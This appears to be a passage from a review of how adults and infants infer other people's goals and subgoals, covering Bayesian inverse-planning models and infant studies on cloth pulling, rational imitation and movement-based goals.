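A list of places is a limited way to describe what someone wants, because people are often happy with either of two things, or need two things in any order. *Interpreting actions by attributing compositional desires* (Velez-Ginorio, Siegel and colleagues, 2017) represents such desires by combining simple goals with "and", "or" and "then". For example, someone may want either coffee and milk or just tea, and a scone afterwards. There are three ways to satisfy this desire, which the paper calls intentions: tea then scone, coffee then milk then scone, or milk then coffee then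 scone. The agent tends to choose the intention with the greatest reward after costs, and the observer adds up the probability of the observed actions over all the intentions that a desire allows. The observer's prior favours desires with shorter expressions.

Suppose an agent goes to A and then to C, though the opposite order would have been just as easy. The desire "A then C" allows only that order, while "A and C" allows both and so predicts the observed order only half the time. The evidence therefore favours "A then C" by two to one after one day, and by four to one if the agent does the same the next day. In an experiment with 33 people and 19 sets of paths, participants also favoured the ordered desire, and more strongly after two identical days. The full model's predictions had a correlation of 0.92 with their ratings, compared with 0.80 for a version that checked only whether a desire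 was compatible with the actions and otherwise favoured simpler desires. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 0.009 to 0.18, so the advantage could be very small. Participants rated only the three desires ranked most probable by the full model and could not propose their own.

"Or" is particularly useful for working out why someone makes a stop. If the woman goes to a supermarket when the bakery is closed, the observer can infer "bakery or supermarket", which suggests that she wants bread and doesn't much mind where she gets it. But the notation has no term for "in order to", so "bakery then home" gives the sequence but not the purpose.

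### Wanting what someone else wants

The woman who buys bread for her mother has a goal that depends on another person's goal. Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009), in *Help or Hinder*, model this by putting one agent's reward inside another's. Their animations show a small agent that wants to reach a flower or a tree and a large agent that can push both the small agent and a boulder. If the large agent has a social goal, its reward is:

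R_large = ρ × E[R_small] − C

E[R_small] is the reward that the large agent expects the small one to get, C is the cost of the large agent's own action, and ρ is how much the large agent cares about the small one's reward. The large agent helps if ρ is positive and hinders if it is negative. The model infers both agents' goals together, so the observer doesn't have to know in advance what the small agent wants.

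This definition covers very different movements. The large agent can help by pushing the small one forward, by moving the boulder or by getting out of the way. In one scenario, it pushes the boulder off the small agent's shortest path to the flower and later pushes the small agent onto the flower. The first push takes effort and brings the large agent nothing it wants for itself. An observer who considers only the flower and the tree as the large agent's possible goals can't explain that push, but it is an efficient way to help the small agent reach its goal.

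Twenty adults judged 96 clips, cut from 24 scenarios at four points each. The inverse planning model's predictions had a correlation of 0.83 with their judgements over all goals, 0.86 for helping alone and 0.81 for hindering alone. A rival model that used ten visual cues, such as distances and changes in distance, had an overall correlation of 0.77. The difference is modest, but the rival had an advantage because Ullman and colleagues fitted its cue weights to the participants' own answers. *The mentalistic basis of core social cognition* (Hamlin, Ullman and colleagues, 2013) later combined this kind of modelling with experiments on ten-month-olds.

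The model treats the other agent's success as something the helper wants for its own sake, because ρ is part of the helper's reward. A porter paid to move boulders would behave the same way while the pay lasted. An observer can tell whose goal the help serves by watching it, but has to see whether the helper continues after the pay stops to learn why the helper cares.

### Subgoals that make planning easier

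All these models infer subgoals, but none includes a reason for a planner to have them. One reason is that long plans are difficult to work out. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of someone who has to get from work to a post office and doesn't know the way. She knows the way to the café where she stops every morning, and the way from there to the post office is easy. Going via the café may take a little longer, but she doesn't have to work out a new route.

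The saving can be large. Suppose someone plans on an open grid by checking every square one step away, then every square two steps away, and so on. To find a goal ten steps away, she may have to check 221 squares. If she first plans to a midpoint five steps away and then plans the rest, she checks at most 61 squares twice, or 122. Correa and colleagues express the trade-off like this:

V(s) = max over z of [−steps(s, z) − search(s, z) + V(z)]

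Here z is either an available subgoal or the final goal, "steps" is the length of the route to it, and "search" is the time needed to find that route. The best subgoals give the highest average value over all the trips a person might make. How much a subgoal helps depends on how the person plans. A planner who wanders at random until she finds the goal never does better with a subgoal and usually does worse.

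To test the theory, Correa and colleagues had 806 people find their way around 30 different networks of eight places, then asked them which places they would visit on the way or use as subgoals. Among the theories that derive subgoals from a purpose they serve, a version based on how much effort planning takes best predicted the answers. A simpler measure, how often a place lies on the shortest routes between other places, predicted them even better. Correa and colleagues suggest that people may use something like this measure as a shortcut for choosing subgoals.

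The evidence comes mainly from what people said about their subgoals, after instructions that told them setting subgoals might help. Their routes gave weaker evidence. When participants took one of several equally short routes, it was consistent with the subgoal they later named 75.3% of the time, compared with 70.5% if they had chosen among those routes at random. Participants were asked about their subgoals minutes after the trips, which may have weakened the connection.

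If the theory is right, a subgoal can be real in the sense that a person has it in mind and uses it to find her way. The place only has to be easy to find and easy to continue from. She doesn't have to want to be there for its own sake, or to get something there for the next stage, as she gets bread at the bakery. An observer who assumes that planning takes no effort will misread such a subgoal. If it lies off the shortest route, the detour looks like a wish to visit the café. If it lies on one of several equally short routes, her regular choice of that route looks like the pattern that revealed the lists in the warehouse. An observer can check by watching her as she gets to know the area. She should stop making a detour that only made planning easier once she has learned the direct way, but continue making one if she went for the coffee.

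Practice doesn't remove every detour of this kind. *A space of goals* discusses "aiming off", a technique that mountaineers use in poor visibility. A walker looking for a bridge in fog deliberately heads for a point on the stream well to the left of it, so that when she reaches the water she knows to turn right. If she aimed straight for the bridge and missed, she wouldn't know which way to turn. An observer with a clear view would see her walk to an empty stretch of bank every time, wherever she started, and then turn towards the bridge. M3 would correctly infer, with great confidence, that she meant to reach that stretch of bank, but it matters to her only as a way of finding the bridge.

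## How infants tell a means from an end

In the maze and warehouse experiments, adults judged where an agent meant to stop, but nobody asked them what the stop was for. Developmental psychologists have come closer to testing this with infants. They show an infant a person using one thing to get another, such as pulling a cloth to bring a toy within reach. Then they rearrange the scene so that the same means would lead to a different end. Infants can't answer in words, so the psychologists use their reactions as evidence of whether they thought the person wanted the cloth or the toy. Twelve-month-olds generally treat the toy as the goal. Eight-month-olds often don't, and some seem to think the person wants the cloth.

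### Measuring what infants find new

Infants tend to look longer at events that differ from what they are used to. Researchers therefore show an infant the same event until the infant loses interest, a process called habituation, and then show two altered versions. In a common procedure, each showing ends when the infant has looked away for two seconds. The repetitions end when total looking time over three showings in a row has fallen to half of what it was at the start. If infants then look longer at one altered version, that alteration was probably more important to them.

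The psychologist Amanda Woodward applied this method to goals in 1998. *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, by Woo, Liu and Spelke, describes her design and builds on it. An actor sits behind two objects, say a bear on the left and a ball on the right, and repeatedly reaches for the bear. The objects then change places. In one test event, the actor reaches left again and touches the ball, and in the other she reaches right and touches the bear. An infant who had noticed only the movement should look longer at the reach to the right, because that movement is new. But infants of six and nine months looked longer at the familiar movement to the left, which now ended at the ball. They seem to have remembered the earlier reaches mainly as reaches for the bear.

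A sceptic can explain this without goals. The infants may simply have associated the hand with the bear, or the moving hand may have drawn their attention to the bear so that they remembered it better. Guajardo and Woodward provide some evidence against this in *Is Agency Skin Deep*. Infants of seven and twelve months focused on the relation between a hand and its goal when they watched a bare hand grasp objects, but not when the hand wore a glove. A gloved hand touches the object just as often and should draw attention to it just as well, so contact and attention are not enough to produce the effect. But the glove itself may have distracted the infants, or they might form associations only with things they recognise as hands.

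Researchers also disagree about what looking time measures. *Investigating looking and social looking measures* (Dunn and Bremner, 2016) notes that some researchers attribute infants' longer looking to perceptual preferences and doubt that it reflects a violated expectation. Researchers can rule out the simplest preferences, such as a general fondness for bears, by making the bear the goal for half the infants and the ball the goal for the rest. *Looking Ahead* also points out that looking times don't show whether an infant anticipated anything. An infant may look longer because it had predicted a reach for the bear, or because it noticed the mismatch only once the hand was on the ball.

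### Object, place or movement

The repeated reach in Woodward's design is ambiguous in the same way as the woman's walk to the bakery. The actor might want the bear, want to touch that spot on the table, or be making that movement for its own sake. Six-month-olds favour the bear as the goal, possibly because they already expect people to reach for objects.

Woo and colleagues tested infants who may not have that expectation yet. Twenty infants aged three months, too young to reach for objects themselves, watched the usual reaches. The objects changed colour and a bell rang when the actor touched them, to make it clear that her touch had an effect. After the swap, the infants looked for the same average time, 22.0 seconds, whether the actor went to a new object or to a new place. Other three-month-olds then saw less ambiguous evidence. In one experiment, the actor reached for the same object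 wherever it was, and in another she reached for the same place whatever was there. These infants learned the goal that fitted what they had seen. They did not draw such conclusions from passive movements.

Woo and colleagues conclude that very young infants see reaches as having goals but are open-minded about what the goals are. In Bayesian terms, these infants give objects and places nearly equal prior probability as goals, while six-month-olds favour objects. Infants of both ages can learn from evidence that distinguishes the two kinds of goal, but they will draw different conclusions from ambiguous evidence. Equal looking times are weak support for this view, because infants who had understood nothing would also look equally. The argument depends mostly on the later experiments, in which infants of the same age did distinguish between the test events.

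In all of these experiments, though, the actor performs only one action. An infant may know that the hand is going to the bear without seeing any action as a means to something else. To test whether infants can tell a means from an end, the researchers needed an action with at least two steps.

### Pulling a cloth to reach a toy

Sommerville and Woodward (2005), in *Pulling out the intentional structure of action*, used a sequence of actions that infants learn to carry out towards the end of their first year. Two cloths lay side by side, each with a different toy at its far end. A woman took hold of one cloth, pulled it towards her until the toy was close, and picked up the toy. She repeated this with the same cloth and toy until the infant lost interest.

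The researchers then swapped the toys. In the test events, the woman took hold of the near edge of a cloth and looked towards the toy on it, but did not pull the cloth or touch the toy. The infant therefore had to interpret her action from the first step alone.

| Test event | What stays the same | What changes | Infants should look longer here if they think she wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cloth, same toy | The toy at the far end | The cloth she grasps | The cloth |
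| Same cloth, new toy | The cloth she grasps | The toy at the far end | The toy |

Twelve-month-olds looked longer when an actor took hold of the same cloth with a new toy on it than when she switched to the other cloth. This is what we would expect if they saw the cloth only as a way of getting the toy. Ten-month-olds as a group showed no systematic difference.

The swap tests whether infants expect the woman to switch cloths. If she wants the toy, she should switch when the toy moves, just as a woman who wants bread for her mother should change shops when the bakery closes. The swap also rules out that infants had only learned to see each cloth and its toy as one thing, because both combinations of cloth and toy are new after the swap.

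It does not rule out a simpler kind of learning, noticing that pulling the cloth is always followed by grasping a particular toy. Sommerville and Woodward therefore showed a control group the same actions in the same order, but with the toy lying beside the cloth. The woman grasped the cloth, pulled it and then grasped the toy. The pull still predicted the grasp of the toy perfectly, but it did nothing to bring the toy closer. Gerson, Mahajan and colleagues (2015), in *Shifting goals*, report that the infants in this group did not treat the grasp of the cloth as directed at the toy.

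The twelve-month-olds connected pulling the cloth to the toy only when the pull helped the woman get the toy. An infant who learned only from the order of events would have reacted the same way in both conditions. An inverse planner would make the same distinction as the twelve-month-olds. If the toy is on the cloth, wanting the toy explains both the pull and the grasp. If the toy is beside the cloth, it explains only the grasp, and the pull is wasted effort unless the woman also wanted something from the cloth.

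Pulling the cloth visibly brings the toy closer, unlike a stop in M3's mazes, so an observer can treat the pull as a means without adding a second goal.

The infants in the control group may have thought that the woman wanted the cloth for its own sake, or they may have seen no goal in the pull at all. *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action* describes the same uncertainty about another odd action, in which a person stretches out an arm and rests the back of the hand on an object. Infants don't treat this as an ordinary reach, but researchers can't tell whether they see no goal in it or a different one. So the control is good evidence that an efficient step towards a known goal needs no explanation of its own, but it isn't evidence for the other half of the working rule, that observers infer a separate goal for a step that serves no known one.

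Woodward and Sommerville had already found the same pattern in *Twelve-Month-Old Infants Interpret Action in Context*, published in 2000. Some infants watched a person touch the lid of a box, an action that is hard to interpret by itself, in a sequence that ended with the person grasping a toy inside. When these infants later saw the touch alone, they treated it as directed at the toy. Infants did not do this when the actions came in the same order but had no causal connection.

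The box task adds to the evidence from the cloth task because its ambiguous step is so slight. Pulling a cloth has a visible result even if the observer doesn't know what the pull is for, whereas a hand resting on a lid could mean almost anything. When the touch led to nothing, the infants interpreted it using what they had seen it lead to earlier.

In both experiments, the "end" is only the last thing the person takes. She may want the toy for some further purpose, such as giving it to a child. Gerson and colleagues similarly note that a man's reach for a spoon looks the same whether he wants to stir soup or feed a baby. The experiments show that infants can identify a goal beyond the first object a person touches. They can't show that infants think the person wants the toy for its own sake, because the scene contains nothing the toy could be used to get or do. In their review, *The emergence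 of intention attribution in infancy*, Woodward, Sommerville and colleagues (2009) accordingly write of concrete and higher-order goals, and a higher-order goal is not necessarily the final one.

### Learning by doing

The change between eight and twelve months comes at about the time infants learn to use means themselves. The psychologist Peter Willatts gave eight-month-olds toys that they could reach only by pulling a cloth. Sometimes they kept their eyes on the toy while steadily drawing it in, which looked clearly intentional. Infants who are just learning to do this tend to concentrate on the cloth, and they shift their attention to the toy as they become more skilled. An infant who pulls the cloth and then notices that the toy has arrived has not used the cloth as a means, even though the result is the same.

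Later researchers turned this description into a scoring rule. They count an infant's action as planful if the infant watches the toy while pulling the cloth in one continuous movement, then touches the toy within three seconds. Sommerville and Woodward found that ten-month-olds who did well on such problems paid more attention to the toy when they watched someone else pull a cloth, while those who did poorly paid more attention to the cloth. This may be why ten-month-olds as a group showed no preference. Sommerville, Woodward and Needham (2005) cite this result and one on pointing as cases where infants' skill at an action went together with how they interpreted it in others.

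This correlation has several possible explanations. Pulling cloths might teach infants what pulling is for, or infants who mature early might be better at both tasks. To find out, Gerson and colleagues trained 48 eight-month-olds. Each infant had four attempts at pulling a cloth to get a toy, five more after watching an experimenter do it, and then four more without a demonstration. No one guided the infants' hands. They improved on average, but unevenly, and 25 of the 48 were planful on at least three of the last four attempts. A different person then showed all the infants the events with the two cloths in another room.

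The half of the group that had become planful looked about 2.4 seconds longer at the same cloth with the new toy, as twelve-month-olds do. The other half looked about 2.7 seconds longer at the new cloth with the same toy, as if they thought the woman had wanted the cloth. Infants' skill after the training predicted how they reacted, but their skill before it did not.

Another 48 infants had no practice. Some watched the experimenter solve the problems, and the rest handled the cloths and toys separately without ever seeing one used to get the other. The watching group paid close attention and saw an average of 24 well-executed pulls, nearly four times as many as the trained infants had carried out themselves. Neither group looked reliably longer at either test event. Similarly, in an earlier experiment by Sommerville, Hildebrand and Crane, ten-month-olds who practised with a cane came to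 see another person's use of it as directed at the toy, but those who only watched did not.

Gerson and colleagues conclude that acting gives infants something that watching doesn't, at least at this age. Their results are better evidence that struggling with the cloth drew infants' attention to the cloth than that mastering it drew their attention to the toy. The less successful infants differed significantly from the infants who had no practice (p = 0.03), but the successful infants did not (p = 0.095).

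The successful and unsuccessful groups were also based on the infants' own performance, not random assignment. The groups didn't differ in age, attention during the session or skill beforehand, but they may have differed in something nobody measured, such as readiness to learn. Infants' skill before and after training accounted for only about 5% of the variation in their preferences, after adjusting for the number of predictors. Another thirty infants started this experiment but were left out of the analysis, mostly because of distress or experimenter error. Exclusions at this rate are normal in infant research, but they leave small groups and uncertain estimates.

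Chung, Filippi and Woodward (2024), in *Infant action understanding*, ran a stronger test with 80 nine-month-olds. They randomly assigned infants to practise with a cane either before or after the main task, and measured which toy infants chose instead of how long they looked. In the task, an experimenter placed the crook of a cane round one of two toys and said "Oooh!" without moving it. The infant could then take either toy. Infants who had already practised took the toy inside the crook 63% of the time, compared with 52% for those who had not yet practised; chance was 50%.

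This also bears on the objection about attention. All the infants saw the cane single out one toy, and both groups spent similar shares of the time looking at that toy. If the cane had worked only by making the toy more noticeable, the infants without practice should also have chosen it more often.

Practice helped most among infants whose parents had reported weaker skills of this kind. Among infants who had not practised yet, those with better skills were more likely to choose the experimenter's toy. But Chung and colleagues did not reproduce the earlier experiment's central finding, that how well infants used the cane after training predicted how well they understood the experimenter. One possible reason is that the infants in this experiment got the toy at the end of every trial, whether or not they had fetched it, so even the clumsy ones could have learned that the cane was connected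 with getting toys. If so, succeeding at the action may matter less than repeatedly finding that it is connected with getting the toy.

### What practice might teach

The formal models suggest a simple explanation for these results. An observer has to know what a step brings about to see that it is a means. In the Markov decision problem, the transitions represent this knowledge. If an infant doesn't know that pulling the cloth moves the toy, the pull looks useless for getting the toy, and the infant may reasonably conclude that the woman wanted the cloth. The observer who doesn't know about the mother makes the same mistake in inferring that the woman likes bakeries. On this view, practice with cloths teaches infants what pulling a cloth does but doesn't change how they infer goals.

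But the infants who watched 24 pulls had plenty of opportunity to learn that pulling a cloth brings the toy, and it made no measurable difference. Either they didn't learn this, or they learned it and didn't use it. Gerson and colleagues suggest several reasons why watching may have been less effective than acting. Infants who act can set their own pace and repeat whatever they haven't understood, which infants who watch can't do. Infants also have trouble applying what they know about goals to a new person or place, and the test involved both. What they learn from their own actions may carry over better. Another proposal is that acting and watching draw on shared representations in the brain, so infants interpret an action more easily once they can perform it. We can't tell from the looking times which of these explanations is right.

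A similar dispute concerns much younger infants. Sommerville and colleagues gave three-month-olds Velcro mittens that let them pick up toys before they could grasp. After using the mittens, these infants reacted when another person reached for a different goal, but infants without the training did not. Many psychologists took this as evidence that infants first learn about goals from their own actions.

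Woo and colleagues object that infants understand many actions they have never performed. Long before they can jump or climb, infants treat a figure that jumps over a barrier or climbs a hill as having a goal. Woo and colleagues also suggest that infants learned something more specific from the mittens, that touching an object with a mitten makes the object move. In support, they note that infants trained with mittens reacted to a change of goal only when the actor also wore a mitten. Their results with untrained three-month-olds also count against the idea that infants need practice before they can attribute any goal to a reach. But those results don't show that three-month-olds can connect two steps, because the actor in those experiments took only one.

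So infants seem able to attribute some goals without practice, and practice seems to help them with particular means. The evidence that practice helps is narrower than the number of experiments suggests. Woodward or Sommerville worked on every experiment described so far on how infants interpret another person's use of a cloth, a cane or a box, and most of the groups were small. Similar results from other laboratories, with other tasks, therefore add more support than another cloth experiment would.

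### Whom the infant thinks is helping

A different group of researchers put on a puppet show for 24 eight-month-old infants and 24 fifteen-month-old toddlers. A bear tried to open one of two boxes, each with a different toy inside. It couldn't lift the lid until a rabbit helped, and then the bear took hold of the toy. Two rabbits took turns helping. A pair of hands then swapped the toys while the rabbits watched. One rabbit opened the box the bear had struggled with, and the other opened the box that now held the bear's toy. Afterward, an experimenter held out the two rabbits and asked each child which one they liked.

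Twenty-one of the toddlers reached for the rabbit that had opened the box containing the bear's toy, while 20 of the eight-month-olds reached for the rabbit that had opened the original box. The two age groups had strong, opposite preferences. If children like a character who gives the bear what it wants, the toddlers thought the bear wanted the toy, and the eight-month-olds thought it wanted the original box open.

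The younger infants may instead have liked the rabbit that acted on the same box as the bear because it copied the bear. To test this, the researchers showed sixteen other eight-month-olds a version in which the boxes were already open and the bear took its toy directly. The hands then swapped the toys and closed the boxes, and each rabbit opened one as before. When the two rabbits later appeared side by side, infants spent 58% of their looking time on the one that had opened the box containing the bear's toy. Infants of this age can therefore favour whoever provides the toy if they have seen the bear take it directly, and they failed to do so only when the bear had to open a box first.

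In the last experiment, the rabbits left the stage as soon as they had opened a box, so it was unlikely that either wanted a toy for itself. Eight-month-olds who had seen the bear take its toy directly still looked more at the rabbit that gave access to that toy (57% of the time), as did toddlers who had seen the version with the closed box (56%).

These later preferences were much weaker than the ones in the first experiment, and the researchers measured them differently. The pandemic had stopped laboratory visits, so the infants watched on a screen at home, and the researchers recorded where the infants looked instead of which puppet they reached for. The change in method could explain part of the reversal in the eight-month-olds.

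This interpretation depends on the claim that infants prefer helpers, which is also in doubt. At least one attempt to replicate the original finding, with fifteen-month-olds, did not find the preference. But if infants had no interest in helpers at all, it would be hard to explain why, in the first experiment, nearly all the children in each age group made the same choice and the two groups made opposite choices.

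The eight-month-olds' mistake would mislead a helper only after the toys were swapped. The infants had correctly seen which box the bear was trying to open, so before the swap, a helper who acted on their interpretation would have opened the right box. After the swap, the helper would open the same box and offer the bear a toy it had never gone for.

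## When the movement itself is taken as the goal

If a jogger runs once round a park and finishes where she started, a helper who offers to drive her round has misunderstood her goal, which is to run rather than to get somewhere. Schachner and Carey (2013), in *Reasoning about 'irrational' actions*, call this a movement-based goal, meaning that the agent intends some aspect of the movement itself, such as jumping, staying in motion or following a pattern. An external goal concerns the agent's surroundings, such as reaching a place or picking something up. An agent with an external goal can switch to another movement that gets the same result, whereas a dancer who took a quicker way across the stage would no longer be doing the dance she intended.

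A movement-based goal need not be a final goal. The jogger may run for her health, and a dancer may dance for applause. Schachner and Carey place movement-based goals at the same level as reaching for a cup, which people also usually do for a further reason.

Many researchers' accounts excluded movement itself as a goal. Schachner and Carey report that Csibra and others held that people see an action as goal-directed only if it efficiently changes something in the world. The looking-time studies also treated movement as the alternative to a goal. In Woodward's design, an infant who looks longer at a new arm movement than at a new object counts as having missed the goal of the reach. Schachner and Carey point out that this infant may have inferred that the goal was to make the original movement.

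### The same movements with and without a purpose

In their first experiment, 128 adults watched an animated character called Tim online. Tim jumped, moved left and came back, jumped, moved right and came back, then jumped and went left again. For 26 of them, the scene also contained coloured balls and boxes, so Tim seemed to be fetching each ball and putting it in the box of the same colour. All 26 said he intended to sort the balls. The other 102 saw the same movements in an empty space, and 50 of them (49%) said that Tim's intention was to make the movements.

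Participants then saw the video again with one more move at the end, and said whether they had expected it. Continuing the pattern meant going right, while sorting the last ball, which was yellow, meant going left to the yellow box. With the balls present, 92% of answers were consistent with sorting. In the empty space, 36 of the 43 people who had named only a movement-based goal expected the pattern to continue. Of the 26 who had named an external goal, 15 did, no better than chance. So people who named the movement as Tim's goal also used that goal to predict his next move.

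Schachner and Carey tested whether these people described the movements only because they had nothing better to say. They asked new participants what Tim was keeping secret, which the video did not reveal, and nobody said that it was his movements. The researchers also made a version in which Tim was asleep while a machine pushed him along the same path. None of the 30 people who took this movement to be unintentional called it his goal, compared with 14 of the 30 who saw him move by himself.

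In the empty space, unlike in the scene with the balls, Tim's movements changed nothing and were not an efficient way to do anything. To find out which difference mattered, Schachner and Carey showed 154 people a version in which Tim held a star and hopped towards a box with a star on it. In most conditions he then hopped back, sometimes more than once.

| Tim's path | Where he ends up | People who named a movement-based goal |
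|---|---|---|
| Towards the box | Nearer the box | 0% |
| Towards, away | Where he started | 33% |
| Towards, away, towards | Nearer the box | 40% |
| Towards, away, towards, away | Where he started | 43% |
| Towards, away, towards, away, towards | Nearer the box | 33% |

People inferred a movement-based goal about as often when Tim took a wasteful path and finished nearer the box as when he ended up where he started. If they had inferred this goal because nothing had changed, they should have done so mainly when he ended up where he started. Inefficiency therefore explains the results better than the lack of an effect.

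On each of the inefficient paths, 40% to 53% of people still named an external goal. Some thought Tim wanted to put the star in the box but kept hesitating, and others thought he was teasing the box.

### Why observers consider the movement last

Every possible movement perfectly fits some movement-based goal, but people don't explain every movement that way. Schachner and Carey attribute this to the same Bayesian Occam's razor that keeps M3 from inferring a subgoal at every bend, because the prior is divided among so many possible movement-based goals that each gets only a tiny share.

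Suppose Tim has three options at each of six steps, which makes 729 possible routines. The observer gives movement-based goals a total prior of 0.1 and divides it equally among the routines, so the one Tim performs gets about 0.00014. If there are balls to sort, the observer might give sorting a prior of 0.3 and expect a sorter to take exactly this path half the time. The product is 0.15, so sorting is about 1,100 times as probable as the routine.

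Now suppose there are no balls, and no external goal the observer can think of makes Tim's steps likelier than chance. If these goals share the remaining prior of 0.9, they are still nine times as probable as the routine after Tim has performed it once. Then he repeats the same six steps. An agent who wanted that routine would certainly repeat them, while an agent moving at random would do so once in 729 times, so the odds are now 81 to 1 in favour of the routine.

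Repetition matters a great deal in this calculation, but in the experiment with the star, further trips back and forth did not noticeably increase the share of movement-based answers. This is perhaps because people had broad goals in mind, such as "to bounce around", which a single trip back fits well enough. Schachner and Carey suggest that a repeated pattern may help in other ways. It is unlikely to happen by accident, so it is evidence that the agent is moving on purpose, and an agent that keeps retracing its path is probably not heading for any one place.

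### A mouse, a dog and a house

Young children can't say what they think an agent intended, so researchers look at what they copy. In *Twelve- and 18-month-olds copy actions in terms of goals* (Carpenter, Call and Tomasello, 2005), an adult made a toy mouse hop across a mat with sound effects. When the mouse ended up in a toy house, infants of both ages usually just put it in the house. When there was no house, they copied the hopping and the sounds. Carpenter and colleagues conclude that infants treated the hopping as a means when there was a house and as the adult's only goal when there wasn't.

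Schachner and Carey later found the same pattern in adults, but copying is weaker evidence than a verbal answer. Without a house, infants had little to copy except the hopping, although they could have just set the mouse down at the far end of the mat.

Infants also change what they copy when the visible outcome stays the same. In *Sensitivity to communicative relevance tells young children what to imitate*, Southgate, Chevallier and Csibra showed 39 infants aged 18 months an animal hopping or sliding into a house. Infants who had seen nothing beforehand copied the style of movement on 46% of trials. The rate was 78% when the experimenter had first shown infants the animal in the house and told them that it lived there, but only 37% when infants had discovered for themselves that the animal could go in the house. Southgate and colleagues argue that infants copy whatever seems to be the new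 part of the message. An infant who makes the animal hop may therefore have worked out what the adult wanted to teach without deciding whether hopping was a means or an end.

Carpenter and Tomasello also worked on a follow-up that kept the house and varied whether the adult had an easier way in. In *Rational Imitation in 12-Month-Old Infants*, Schwier, van Maanen and colleagues (2006) showed 32 infants a toy dog that walked up to the door, paused, and then jumped in through the chimney. During the demonstration, the door was locked for half the infants and open for the other half. It was always open when the infants had their turn.

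The locked door, like the wall in the maze experiments, makes the roundabout route the efficient one. If infants reason like the adults in those experiments, they should not see using the chimney as a goal in itself when the door is locked. In the locked-door group, 7 of 16 infants (44%) used the chimney at least once, compared with 13 of 16 (81%) when the dog could have used the door. But the difference came almost entirely from the second of two trials, and the groups did not differ reliably on the first, so the result only modestly supports the idea that one-year-olds interpret actions this way.

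### Turning on a lamp with the forehead

Gergely, Bekkering and Király had earlier run the best-known experiment of this kind, reported in *Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds*. It built on Andrew Meltzoff's finding that infants who had watched an adult turn on a lamp by bending down and pressing it with his forehead often did the same a week later, though pressing it by hand is much easier. Gergely and colleagues gave the adult a blanket. In one condition she held it around her with both hands, and in the other her hands lay free on the table. A week later, 69% of the infants who had seen her hands free used their heads, compared with 21% of those who had seen her hands occupied.

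On the original interpretation, infants assume that an adult who uses her head when her hands are free must have a reason, and they copy her to find out what it is. When she is holding a blanket, that explains why she uses her head, and the reason doesn't apply to the infant, whose hands are free. This is close to the rule about efficient and inefficient steps, but here the infant infers that using the head has some unknown advantage, and so still treats the odd movement as a means.

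In *Beyond rational imitation*, Király, Csibra and Gergely, two of whom were among the original researchers, concede that this reading was nearly impossible to falsify, because both copying and not copying counted as evidence that infants had reasoned about efficiency. It also left unclear why infants bent down to try another way of turning on the light, since all of them also used their hands, which was efficient, and typically did so first.

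In the revised account, an adult who looks at an infant and speaks to it signals that there is something to learn. From the demonstration with the blanket, the infant learns that touching the lamp lights it. From the demonstration with free hands, it also learns a subgoal, that one should touch the lamp with one's head. Király and colleagues support this account with their finding that infants copied the head action only when the adult had addressed them. The account explains why infants do both things, but it treats the head touch as part of how one uses this lamp, not as a means with a hidden advantage or as something the adult enjoys.

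Other researchers doubt that the infants were reasoning about the adult's choices. Bekkering, who had worked on the original experiment, later proposed with Markus Paulus and colleagues that the infants copied through motor resonance, in which watching an action activates the observer's own motor program for it. Infants put their hands on the table for balance when they lean forward. The adult with free hands also had hers on the table, but the adult in the blanket did not, so her posture matched the infants' less closely. Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017), in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, describe tests of this explanation by Paulus's group, in which infants copied most when the adult's hands were on the table, even if each hand was holding down a ball. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model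 of infant imitation*, reply that these results have other explanations.

One such explanation is that an adult wrapped in a blanket looks strange, which distracts infants from what she does with her head. In *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012) began by reproducing the original difference, with 71% of infants copying the adult when her hands were free and 29% when they were occupied. In another condition, the adult wrapped herself up five minutes earlier and played ball with the infant without using her hands. Her hands were still occupied when she lit the lamp, but 73% of infants copied her.

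This is hard to explain on the original reading, because these infants had more time to notice that the adult couldn't use her hands. It is equally hard to explain by motor resonance, because her posture still didn't match theirs. A defender of the original reading could answer that she was free to put the blanket down, and that after five minutes holding it looked more like a choice than a constraint. Heimann and colleagues mention an experiment in which 12-month-olds copied selectively only if the adult's hands were tied to the table, which suggests that a blanket is a weak constraint. Beisert and colleagues' other test was less decisive. When they put red smiley faces on the table next to an adult with free hands, 53% of infants copied her, a rate that did not differ reliably from either original condition.

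Several laboratories, including those of researchers who reject the original explanation, have found a difference between free and occupied hands, but not every study has. Heimann and colleagues found no significant difference in two experiments with a total of 63 children. The adults in these experiments did not pretend to be cold or give other cues about the blanket. One of the groups also had only ten children, so the experiments could easily have missed a moderate effect. The experiment with the dog and the chimney is less open to the rival explanations, because there was no blanket and the adult's posture did not change, but its result needs a larger replication.

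### When an awkward means looks like an end

The adults who watched Tim made a sensible inference, given that they could see the whole scene and had no reason to think he was clumsy or mistaken. With poorer information, the same reasoning can lead observers to mistake a means for an end.

Suppose a man with a stiff shoulder lifts his cup in a wide arc. An observer who assumes that he could lift it straight will see wasted effort, and may explain it as a flourish that he enjoys. Watching him for longer reinforces the mistake, because he makes the same arc at every table, and repetition across different settings is what convinced people in the maze experiments that a detour was intended. Ordinary clumsiness is easier to recognise because a clumsy person goes wrong in a different way each time. Allowing for more random error doesn't help with the stiff shoulder. The observer has to know that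 lifting the cup straight is harder for this man than it would be for someone else.

Adults readily stop treating a movement as the goal when they can see what is causing it, as they did when the machine pushed Tim. Young children can also infer a goal from a failed attempt. Schwier and colleagues cite an experiment by Meltzoff in which 18-month-olds watched an adult try and fail to do something, then produced the result she had been trying for. A later experiment did not find this in 12-month-olds. The man with the stiff shoulder is a harder case because he gets his tea, so observers see no failure.

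A false belief can mislead an observer in the same way. In the experiment with the dog, the adult tapped on the open door and said that it was open, so infants could tell that she knew. If she had instead found the door locked, and someone had then opened it without her knowing, she would still have sent the dog down the chimney, which was an efficient route as far as she knew. An observer who assumed that she knew the door was open would conclude that she wanted the dog to use the chimney. The model by Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues can avoid this error because it infers beliefs along with desires, but a desire for the dog to use the chimney and a false belief that the door is locked both predict the same jump. An observer could distinguish them by finding out whether she saw that the door was open, or by watching what she does after somebody tells her.

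The hardest case is a goal that the observer has never heard of. Someone who doesn't know that shoppers tap melons to check whether they are ripe will see a man knock on one melon after another, change nothing, and put most of them back. The knocking serves no external goal this observer can think of, but it is clearly intentional and follows a pattern, so the observer should conclude that the man likes knocking on melons.

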